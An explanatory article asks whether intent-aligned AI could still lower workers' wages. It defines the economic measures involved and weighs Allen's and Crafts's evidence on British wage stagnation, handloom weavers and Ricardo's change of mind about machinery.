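# Can intent-aligned AI still immiserate workers? Lessons from early industrial wage stagnation

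## What do "intent-aligned" and "immiserate" mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, wants it to do. Much AI safety research aims to build such systems. Economists study how AI will affect wages, and they often look for comparison to the British Industrial Revolution of roughly the 1760s to the 1830s, when machines took over work such as spinning and real wages grew very slowly. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recounts that the economic historian Robert Allen called the early decades of the nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Both lines of research bear on whether intent-aligned AI could still leave workers poorer for decades. The answer depends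 on what "aligned" and "poorer" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

### Aligned with an operator

Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the standard definition of "intent-aligned" in 2018. An AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect, or buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned, because his definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

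Christiano later used the more specific label "intent alignment", for instance in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He had conceded early on that the definition was very imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "intention" to an AI system.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the term "direct alignment" for something close to intent alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it harms anyone else. They contrast this with social alignment, which takes in the welfare of everyone the system affects. Their version is a little more demanding than Christiano's because they also ask whether the system correctly turns its goals into actions, which he would treat as a matter of competence. They use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, and note that these could be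 different parties. For wages, the relevant operator is usually an employer, who may well have bought the system from someone else.

The definition of intent alignment concerns an AI system's relationship to its operator, but a wage depends on many more people. Suppose an insurer deploys an AI that processes claims honestly and well, just as the insurer wanted. The insurer now needs fewer claims handlers. Those it lets go look for work at other insurers, and the going wage for claims handlers drops, even at firms that have never used the AI. Alternatively, the AI could make insurance cheaper and attract so many customers that the insurer ends up hiring more people at higher pay. Intent alignment is compatible with both outcomes, and people disagree about whether that makes the definition too narrow.

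### Falling wages, stagnant wages and a falling share

"Immiseration" comes from arguments over Karl Marx's account of capitalism, where people have used it in different senses. Marx wrote in the 1840s that wages might rise while profits rose faster, so that workers became materially better off but fell further behind the owners of capital. Workers could have good reason to object to that even though they were not getting poorer. In the strict sense, immiseration is a lasting fall in workers' real income. It differs from wage stagnation, in which real wages stay flat while output grows, and from a fall in the labour share, which can happen while real wages rise.

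The real wage is the money wage divided by the price of what workers buy. If pay and the cost of living both rise by 10%, the real wage stays the same. The labour share is total wages (the wage times the number of workers) divided by national income. If 100 workers earn £6 each in an economy with an income of £1,000, the labour share is 60%.

A very small economy can show how the outcomes differ. It has 100 workers, makes only bread, and starts out baking 1,000 loaves a day. New ovens then double its output. The table lists four possible results.

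| | Loaves baked | Wage (loaves) | All wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ovens | 1,000 | 6 | 600 | 60% |
| Real wage falls | 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 25% |
| Real wage stagnates | 2,000 | 6 | 600 | 30% |
| Real wage rises, share falls | 2,000 | 9 | 900 | 45% |
| Wage keeps pace with output | 2,000 | 12 | 1,200 | 60% |

When the wage rises from six loaves to nine, every worker eats 50% more. Nobody is worse off, and wages haven't stagnated. The labour share still falls by 15 percentage points, because the owners' income rises from 400 loaves to 1,100. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of immiseration.

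In an economy that produces only bread, the labour share always falls when real wages stagnate and output per worker grows. It need not fall when workers buy different goods from those they make. Suppose a country weaves cloth for export and its workers live on bread. Each worker's output of cloth doubles and the price of cloth halves, while money wages and the price of bread stay the same. The real wage, measured in bread, has stagnated. But each worker's output still sells for the same amount, so the labour share is unchanged. The gain has gone to foreign buyers, who pay less for cloth.

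To deal with such cases economists use a second measure, the product wage, which is the money wage divided by the price of what the economy produces. In the cloth country the product wage has doubled, since the same pay would buy twice as much cloth. Crafts writes the labour share as

labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity of output. The labour share is thus the product wage divided by output per worker. Crafts uses the product wage to work out who received the income and the real wage to judge how well workers lived. Mixing the two up can produce a fall in the labour share that never happened, or conceal one that did.

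The distinction also matters for recent American figures. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices has lagged behind productivity since the early 1970s. Until about 2000, nearly all of the gap arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produced. A falling labour share accounted for much of the gap only after that.

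The labour share has other weaknesses as a measure of how workers are doing. The Bureau counts both a chief executive's salary and a low-paid worker's wage as labour income, so the share can hold steady while most workers do worse. The Bureau also has to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on capital, and it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. It cites an estimate that this assumption accounts for about a third of the measured decline in the US labour share. The share also moves with the business cycle, so a dip of a year or so is weak evidence of a lasting decline. After the six recessions up to 2009, it fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average within three quarters of the trough.

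### Why output per worker can rise while wages fall

Two more quantities explain how the table's worse outcomes are possible. The average product of labour is output divided by the number of workers. If ten bakers make 200 loaves, their average product is 20 loaves. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker. If an eleventh baker would raise the total to 212 loaves, the marginal product is 12. In a competitive market the marginal product sets the wage, because an employer gains by hiring as long as the next worker brings in more than they cost.

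Economists generally presume that the average and marginal product of labor rise together, and therefore that higher productivity raises wages. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that theory doesn't guarantee this.

Average output per worker can differ from the wage. Suppose a farm of fixed size grows 200 × √n bushels a year with n workers, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. A hundred workers grow 2,000 bushels, an average of 20 each, but one more worker would add only about 10, so the wage is 10 bushels. Together the workers earn 1,000 bushels, half the crop, and the landowner keeps the other half.

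Then someone invents a machine that can do everything a hand does and rents for 5 bushels a year. The farmer keeps adding machines until the next one would bring in no more than its rent, which happens at 300 machines. With the equivalent of 400 hands, the farm now grows 4,000 bushels. The average product of the 100 human workers has doubled to 40 bushels, but their marginal product has halved to 5. Their wage has also halved to 5, since no farmer will pay a person more than the rent of a machine that does the same job. All 100 still have work, but together they receive 500 bushels, an eighth of the crop, while the machines' owners collect 1,500 and the landowner 2,000.

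Now suppose the invention had been a better plough that doubled what any number of workers could grow. A hundred workers again grow 4,000 bushels, and the average product is again 40. This time an extra worker adds 20 bushels, and the wage doubles. Someone who knew only the output per worker could not tell the two farms apart.

The first result depends on the land being fixed. If the farmer could rent more fields of the same quality at the old price, the hands and machines could be spread over more land, and the marginal product of a hand would stay at 10 bushels. Similarly, Acemoglu and Johnson say that average and marginal product move together if doubling all inputs doubles output and the price of capital doesn't rise when firms demand more of it. How far wages can fall therefore depends partly on what else is scarce.

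### Automation, new tasks and substitution

The machine that replaced the hands automated their work, which means it took over tasks that people did. Software can do this too. The plough doesn't count as automation because it makes people better at a task they keep. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a 1904 remark making the same distinction between two early cotton-spinning machines. The jenny, a small device that people could use at home, "simply multiplied human hands", whereas the factory-based water-frame "was a substitute for human skill".

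Economists who model AI often treat it as automation in this sense. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, AI widens the set of tasks that capital can perform in place of labour. The workforce in that model is fixed and everyone finds a job, so "displacement" means that tasks pass to capital, not that people are out of work. A good deal of displacement can occur at full employment, as it did on the farm.

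New tasks have the opposite effect. They are kinds of work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines, such as driving a locomotive once there were railways. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks raise wages, employment and the labour share together. Automation by itself tends to lower the labour share, but it may raise or lower wages. Wages can rise if automation makes a product so much cheaper that employers need more people for the remaining tasks to meet demand, or if customers spend their savings on things other workers make.

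The last concept is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage change in capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital. Suppose machines get cheaper, so that wages rise by 10% relative to machine rents. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker, which is too little to offset the higher relative wage, so labour's share of income rises. With an elasticity of 2, they use about 20% more, and labour's share falls. Capital and labour mainly complement each other when the elasticity is below one and mainly replace each other when it is above one. The farm machine was a perfect substitute for labour, which means the elasticity was infinite.

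Most of the evidence puts the figure below one. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an unadjusted average of 0.9. The average fell to 0.5 when they corrected for journals' and researchers' preference for large, statistically significant results. It fell to 0.3 when they also gave more weight to the methods they considered best. If these estimates are right, cheaper capital should, if anything, raise labour's share.

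These estimates do not carry over directly to AI, because they describe older kinds of capital, and a loom or a lorry needs a worker in a way that software may not. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, has to rely on indirect evidence for the elasticity of substitution between AI and formally employed workers, and tries values from 0.8 to 1.6, on both sides of 1. Even a low elasticity would not rule out a fall in labour's share of income. Gechert and colleagues note that explanations of such a fall based on automation do not require a high elasticity, because automation changes which tasks capital can do.

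In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises output per worker whatever the elasticity, but its effect on the wage depends on the elasticity. A productivity effect (lower costs, more output, more demand for labour) pushes the wage up, while a displacement effect (capital doing what workers did) pushes it down. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the displacement effect is larger and the wage falls. Under the model's main assumption, that AI and labour are complements, the wage rises but income still shifts towards capital, as with the baker who goes from six loaves to nine.

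## Did British wages really stagnate between 1770 and 1850?

Real wages stagnated for about half of that time. In the figures that Crafts uses, the average British worker could buy only 5% more in 1830 than in 1790, while output per worker grew by 20%. Wages then rose quickly and had almost caught up by 1850, when real wages were 49% higher than in 1770 and output per worker was 54% higher. Economic historians still argue about how completely wages stagnated. They argue more about whether workers' share of national income fell, which is the part of Engels' pause that most worries economists who write about AI.

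### How Allen measured the pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Wages fell behind mainly after 1800. From 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year in his figures and the real wage did not grow at all, whereas in the forty years before 1800 wages had grown slightly faster than output.

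Nobody at the time added up the national wage bill, so Allen had to estimate it. He started with the historian Charles Feinstein's estimates of manual workers' earnings and divided them by the cost of living. He raised the result by 14% to include salaried staff and the self-employed, who earned more, and multiplied it by the number of people at work. He calculated total rent by multiplying rent per acre by the farmed acreage. He then subtracted wages and rent from national income and counted the remainder as profit. He divided this by the value of the country's capital stock (its buildings, machines and so on) to get the profit rate.

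By this method, labour's share of income fell from 56.5% in 1770 to 44.4% in 1860, and the share of profits rose from 21.8% to 47.1%. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share returned to its old level only around 1900.

Profit is estimated as what remains of output after wages and rent, so an error in any of those three figures also affects the profit estimate. Allen's shares of income for 1840 are 49% for labour, 12.5% for land and 38.5% for profits. If labour's true share was 54% and land's share is correct, profits were 33.5% of income, and Allen's profit rate is about 15% too high.

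The 14% is a possible source of error. It stays constant because Allen assumed that salaried and self-employed people made up the same proportion of the workforce throughout. His own later research, as cited by Crafts, suggests otherwise, since it found that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. If many of them lived on salaries, some of what Allen counted as profit was pay. The dating is also imprecise, because estimates of output existed only for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860, and Allen drew smooth lines between them.

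Business records give some support to Allen's profit rates. He cites returns of 9–13% in cotton around 1800 and 12–16% in wool and worsted firms in the 1850s. About half of the wool firms' capital was credit to customers, which earned less, so he puts the return on their buildings and machines above 20%.

### What Crafts changed

Crafts first corrected the headline figures. By Allen's method, output per worker rose 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and newer estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues put the rise at 38%. The 12% rise in real wages was Feinstein's figure. With Allen's cost-of-living index, the rise is 18%. Output per worker therefore grew about twice as fast as real wages, not four times as fast. The economist Carl Frey repeated the 46% and 12% figures in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, as a warning about AI.

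His larger objection concerns prices. The labour-share formula needs the product wage, but Allen had no good series for the price of what Britain produced and used the cost of living instead. To see how much this matters, take Allen's labour share for 1780, 55.3%, and carry it forward:

share in 1840 = 55.3% × (growth in wages) / (growth in output per worker)

| Figures used | Wages, 1780–1840 | Output per worker, 1780–1840 | Labour share in 1840 |
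|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | × 1.12 | × 1.46 | 42% |
| Allen's cost-of-living index, newer output estimates | × 1.21 | × 1.38 | 48% |
| Crafts's product wage, newer output estimates | × 1.44 | × 1.38 | 58% |

The wage rise in the middle row is 21%, not 18%, because it compares five-year averages. The last two rows use the same money wages and output, so the difference in price index alone turns a fall of seven percentage points into a rise of two. The middle row also comes close to the 49% that Allen published for 1840, so his headline figures overstate the fall in his own series.

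The two price indices diverged because Britain exported much of what it made, and its exports were getting cheaper. Crafts cites an index of export prices relative to import prices that fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, which means the same quantity of exports bought 44% fewer imports. As in the earlier example of the cloth-weaving country, part of the gain went to foreign customers.

None of this made workers better off, but it changes the account of who received the gains that did not go to wages. A spinner who spent her wages on bread and rent gained little from cheaper yarn in export markets. On Crafts's figures, the real wage still rose by only 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%.

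| | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Profits, Allen | Profits, Crafts | Land rent, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 25.2% | 15.8% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 38.5% | 28.3% | 12.5% |
| 1850 | 47.4% | 65.3% | 42.1% | 24.2% | 10.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 31.3% | 8.5% |

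Crafts took his rent figures from Allen, so the two agree that landowners lost about 13 percentage points of national income between 1770 and 1860. In Allen's version, capitalists gained those 13 points and took another 12 from workers. In Crafts's version, capitalists gained 14 points, nearly all from landowners, which he calls a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". His profit rate also rises, from 9.8% to 16.9%, but never reaches the 20% that Allen found. Labour's share dips in his series too, but the dip comes before 1800.

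His numbers are not exact either. His share jumps from 59% to 65% and back to 60% in twenty years, which probably reflects a good deal of noise. His wage and output figures imply a share of about 62% for 1860, but he prints 60.2%. He took the share for his base year, 1800, from Allen's data, and he too calculates profits as a remainder.

Allen and Crafts also disagree about the size of the economy, which a better price index cannot settle. As a check, Allen divided money wages by money income, which requires no price index, and found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. He concluded that relative prices alone could not explain the shift. His calculation used Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's older estimates of national income in pounds, whereas Crafts used those of Broadberry and colleagues.

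Other evidence favours Crafts. Allen later studied social tables, in which contemporaries listed how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. Crafts reports that these tables give a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. A separate estimate for 1856 is 57.8%, far above Allen's earlier figures for the 1850s. Labour's share probably did not fall by much between 1800 and 1860, but it is harder to tell whether it rose.

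### Rival wage series

Both Allen and Crafts relied on Feinstein's money wages. Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) estimated the earnings of male and female manual workers from 1770 to 1870, then adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. Earnings are better than wage rates for comparison with national income because they reflect how much people worked. Feinstein's price index is weaker. Allen accepted that some of the price data in a rival index, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, were better than Feinstein's, but when he combined the best of both, the result was much closer to Feinstein's index.

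Clark, the leading optimist, argued that workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts calculates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840 on Clark's estimates, which would mean they grew faster than output per worker. Clark also thought that the economy had grown more slowly than others believed, with output per person rising by 29% between 1760 and 1860, against 73% in Crafts's earlier work.

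The slow-growth half of the argument depends on how rich Britain already was in 1801. Clark thought people had evaded the wartime income tax on a large scale, so earlier historians had underestimated national income in that year. He based this on the rents of land and houses that belonged to charities. Allen objected that those were rents on new lettings, which run ahead of the average when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars. Three writers at the time estimated national income at £204 million to £243 million, in line with the older estimate of £232 million. When Allen used Clark's wages in his own calculations, the shift away from labour became smaller, but a pause remained.

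Another weakness of Clark's wages is that they are day rates, which give a yearly income only if one knows how many days people worked. Researchers have usually assumed 250. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Humphries and Weisdorf avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men in England on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850. These men usually received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the board and lodging at the price of Allen's "respectability basket", which contains enough bread, beer, meat, fuel, clothing and housing for one adult, and then divided total pay by the price of the same basket.

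In the 1780s, for example, a man on a yearly contract received about £11 in cash and keep worth about £6, which together bought 2.9 baskets. In the 1840s such a man received about £22 in cash and keep worth £8, enough for 3.8 baskets. Real income had risen by about a third, close to the 35% that Crafts gives for this series between 1780 and 1840.

There are two reasons for caution about that rise. The sample has only 29 payments for the 1800s and 20 for the 1840s, the decades that matter most. Much of the gain also came from extra work. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate days worked by assuming that day labourers earned as much in a year as men on yearly contracts. Their figures imply about 305 days a year in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s. A six-day week comes to only 313 days a year, so either labourers had almost no days off or the yearly pay in the sample is too high to be typical.

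The next table compares their series with two others. The first is Clark's farm wages, which they converted to annual wages by assuming 250 days of work a year, then divided by the price of the same basket. The second is Feinstein's earnings, adjusted with Allen's cost-of-living index.

| Real wages (1780s = 100) | Feinstein's earnings, Allen's prices | Clark's farm day wages, Allen's basket | Humphries and Weisdorf |
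|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 104 | 95 | 87 |
| 1800s | 104 | 95 | 99 |
| 1810s | 104 | 97 | 102 |
| 1820s | 106 | 111 | 125 |
| 1830s | 109 | 119 | 131 |
| 1840s | 121 | 114 | 133 |

The first column uses five-year averages around 1780, 1790 and so on, and the other two use whole decades, so small differences in timing between columns mean little. Clark's farm wages rise by only 14% here. The 46.5% comes from a slightly different series, but the contrast fits Allen's view that Clark's optimism comes mostly from his price index.

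Newer research has also changed the measurement of prices. Sara Horrell, an economic historian at the London School of Economics (LSE), published another price index in 2023. According to LSE's *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260–1869* (2024), her index moves with Allen's and Clark's until the later eighteenth century, then departs from them as trade and factory goods changed what people bought. Horrell recommends a chained index, which updates the basket of goods at intervals. A fixed basket can miss a fall in the price of goods that households only later began to buy in quantity, such as cotton cloth.

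In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, final version 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson accept that real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. They attribute this to rapid population growth, as do Crafts and Mills (2022), and not to capital taking the gains. They prefer Clark's series for unskilled builders, which is flat through the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800.

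Crafts saw no good reason to prefer Clark's wage estimates, or those of Humphries and Weisdorf, to Feinstein's. His conclusion does not depend on the choice, since either alternative would give labour a larger share by the mid-nineteenth century.

### The comparison with AI

Crafts concluded that industrializing Britain is a poor precedent for what some economists fear from AI, a technology that raises productivity quickly while workers' share of income drops. In his figures, Britain had neither the fast growth nor a lasting drop in workers' share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, and its largest effect came after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers.

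This is an equally good argument against citing the Industrial Revolution as proof that automation lowers labour's share or as reassurance about automation's effects on workers. If machines had reached only a small part of the economy by 1830, we cannot learn from the period what happens when a technology replaces labour quickly and in most occupations at once. National averages can also hide severe losses, and Crafts himself describes mechanisation as devastating for some workers, such as handloom weavers.

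### Where the series agree

Real wages were no lower in the 1840s than in the 1780s in any of these series, so the average worker was not immiserated in the strict sense. But wages grew slowly in all of them. Estimates of total growth from 1780 to 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%, or roughly 0.2% to 0.6% a year, compared with 1.3% a year over the next sixty years in Allen's figures. Every series also shows flat wages at the end of the eighteenth century. They stayed flat until soon after 1800 in Clark's series for builders, until around 1820 in Humphries and Weisdorf's, and until after 1830 in Allen's.

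Allen, Crafts and Clark also agree on the direction in which the shares of land rent and profits moved. Between 1770 and 1860, land rent fell from about a fifth of national income to less than a tenth. The share of profits rose by 6 percentage points in Clark's estimates, 14 in Crafts's and 25 in Allen's.

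## What happened to workers whose trades were mechanised?

Handloom weavers got poorer during the Industrial Revolution, although the average British worker did not. A cotton weaver working at home earned about 240 pence (£1) a week in 1806, but 75 pence by 1830. Many of these weavers had taken up the trade because earlier machines had made it unusually well paid.

### How spinning machines helped weavers

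Making cotton cloth mainly involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, machines reduced this to 2,000 hours in 1780, with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, to 1,000 around 1790, and to 300 around 1795.

Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so merchants needed many more weavers. The number of handloom cotton weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn, took little money to start, and could be done at home, so many former spinners took it up. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

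Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, then stopped trying to keep them out. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought they stopped because the growing cotton trade soon employed anyone the machines replaced. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13.

### How weavers' pay collapsed

Power looms, which wove cloth in factories, came into use about a generation after the spinning machines.

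| | Power looms | Factory weavers | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | few | few | 184,000 |
| 1813 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 212,000 |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 11,000 | 240,000 |
| 1833 | about 100,000 | 75,000 | 213,000 |

The number of handloom weavers stayed at about 240,000 from 1820 until 1831, but their weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning nearly a fifth less. Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

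According to records from near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs took about 5 shillings a week for most of this period. That left the family about 47 shillings for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and less than 8 in 1833.

These earnings are less certain than factory wages. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so their income varied with their output, and piece rates varied between regions and from month to month. Weavers also seem to have worked longer as rates fell. By the 1830s they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If so, their hourly pay fell even more than their weekly pay. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described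 the same decline.

### Why pay fell before jobs disappeared

Factories reduced home weavers' earnings by lowering the price of cloth. Suppose a factory can weave a piece of cloth for 10 pence. No merchant will pay a home weaver more than that for the same piece, so someone who weaves ten pieces a week earns 100 pence. If better looms cut the factory's cost to 5 pence, the same week's work earns 50 pence. The weaver still has work, and will keep doing it at the lower rate if there is no better job. The same thing happened to the farm hands in the earlier example, whose wage fell to the rent of a machine.

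Power looms can't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. About 85% of the fall in weekly pay between 1806 and 1830 had already happened by 1820, when there was only one power loom for every 17 handloom weavers. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were falling in Bolton soon after 1800, when power looms were still hardly faster than handlooms. By the mid-1820s, though, a power loom could do up to seven and a half times the work of a handloom, so the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could in principle produce more than three times as much as all the remaining handloom weavers.

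Pay before 1820 probably also fell because people kept entering the trade, which gained 56,000 weavers between 1806 and 1820, and because the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. In the third edition (1821) of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the economist David Ricardo pointed out that when a war ends, the people it employed compete for other work and push wages down. The family near Colne lost nearly half its income between 1814 and 1816. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse, but their figures better fit a trade that was already overcrowded and that power looms then kept from recovering.

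### Why weavers stayed

By 1820 factory work paid about a quarter more than handloom weaving. The historian David Landes thought weavers stayed at home because they were too obstinate to trade their independence for factory discipline. E. P. Thompson, in his history of the English working class, described families who wove together at home, chose their own mealtimes and could talk or sing as they worked. Joining a factory meant giving this up for long hours under supervision.

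There were also too few factory jobs. Cotton factories took on only 36,000 more workers between 1806 and 1820, and they often preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Lancashire, where a large share of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry. Going back to farm work was probably difficult too, partly because enclosure had reduced the common land that poor families could use.

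As factory employment in cotton grew from 126,000 in 1820 to 331,000 in 1850, the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 to 40,000. This suggests that weavers had stayed at their looms more because factory jobs were scarce than because they were obstinate. We can't tell from these totals how many weavers moved into factories and how many kept weaving until they died while their children went to the mill.

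By 1862 only 3,000 handloom weavers remained, but the cotton industry as a whole employed about 455,000 people, slightly more than in 1831. Replacing the lost jobs had taken the industry thirty years, most of a working life.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, believed for years that machinery benefited workers along with everyone else. He later illustrated his reasoning with stockings. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. Wages would stay the same, and stockings would be cheaper.

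Ricardo repeatedly defended the view that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that it could, and in 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the House of Commons that it did not. According to Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, he also corrected a fellow economist, J. R. McCulloch, who had sided with Barton in January 1820. McCulloch was persuaded, and in March 1821 he published an article arguing that no improvement in machinery could reduce wages. By then Ricardo had changed his own mind. McCulloch complained bitterly, and Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were as demonstrable as the truths of geometry.

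Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced Ricardo. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and in the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, troops violently broke up a huge demonstration in Manchester for political reform, a cause many handloom weavers supported. This influence is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo apparently still held his old view in late November 1820, well after weavers' pay had collapsed. Some of the notes he wrote that autumn on a book by the economist Thomas Malthus come close to his new position. A friend also wrote in his diary that Ricardo had credited the change to an objection the friend raised over dinner.

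### Ricardo's example

Ricardo set out his new view in a chapter called "On Machinery". In his example, a capitalist who produces food and other necessities has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in a stock of necessities that supports his workers for a year. The workers produce £15,000 of goods in that year. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit, a 10% return on his capital, and has £13,000 left to employ the same workers the next year.

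One year, an employer has half his workers build a machine while the other half go on producing food and necessities. He pays everyone as usual, and his total output is still worth £15,000, but £7,500 of that is now the machine. After he takes his £2,000 profit from the £7,500 of food and necessities, only £5,500 is left to employ workers.

| | Before the machine | While building it | With the machine |
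|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for employing workers | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

From then on, the smaller workforce and the machine together produce £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and pay the usual £2,000 profit. The capitalist is no worse off, and may well be better off, because the first person to use a machine can make large profits for a time and because £2,000 buys more once goods are cheaper. The workers have lost 58% of the fund that paid them. Either more than half of them lose their jobs or they all share what is left. In the second case, according to *The Machinery Question*, an encyclopedia article, the real wage falls to less than half of what it was.

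Ricardo came to think he had been wrong to assume that whatever raised the income of capitalists and landlords must also raise total output, on which workers depended. He concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

The example depends on strong assumptions. *The Machinery Question* points out that it has only one capitalist in a closed economy, who can't buy a machine from someone else and builds it without adding to his total capital. Ricardo admitted that he had imagined a sudden invention for clarity. In practice, he wrote, machines arrive gradually and owners usually pay for them out of new savings, without taking money from existing workers. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and he expected those savings to restore the demand for labour before long. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go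 abroad and employ nobody at home. Hollander (2019), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, notes that Ricardo seems to take both sides of the question within this one chapter.

The example also differs from what happened in cotton, where output rose sharply. A closer case in the same chapter is a farmer who employs 100 men and finds that the food of 50 of them could instead feed horses, which would yield a larger crop. Output and profit rise, and 50 men lose their work. Unless his extra income is large enough to employ them in some other way, workers as a class are worse off.

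### Hand spinners and bootmakers

Newer research on women's employment suggests that many spinners whom machines replaced did not soon find other work, contrary to what the Hammonds believed. Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population (*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article). Nearly all were women, and they spun wool and flax as well as cotton. Many fitted spinning around other jobs and relied on it in seasons without farm work. By 1851 textile factories employed less than 1% of the population in jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

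Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used descriptions of the work available to women in particular places. These came from the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who travelled the country around 1770, and from 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey on poor relief in 1834. In the survey, 34% of parishes reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one had little or irregular work for women. In 1834, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

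This is good evidence that women lost work on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much of that loss machines caused. Farming also changed over those sixty years, and comparing the same places before and after can't separate the two causes. However, several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, which supports Schneider's explanation.

English bootmakers fared much better. Sewing machines reached their trade in the late 1850s, and workers who used the new methods could make more than four times as much as before. Hillary Vipond, an economic historian, used individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to track jobs within the industry. Her abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), reports that 152,000 traditional jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their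 jobs, and the old trades shrank mainly because young men stopped entering them.

Vipond's early results, in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020), were gloomier. She estimated that about 30,000 women had become unemployed and 110,000 men had been displaced. She found that nearly every county lost 90% of its binders, who sewed the upper parts of boots by hand. The sewing machinists who replaced them worked mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so binders elsewhere would have had to move to get one of the new jobs.

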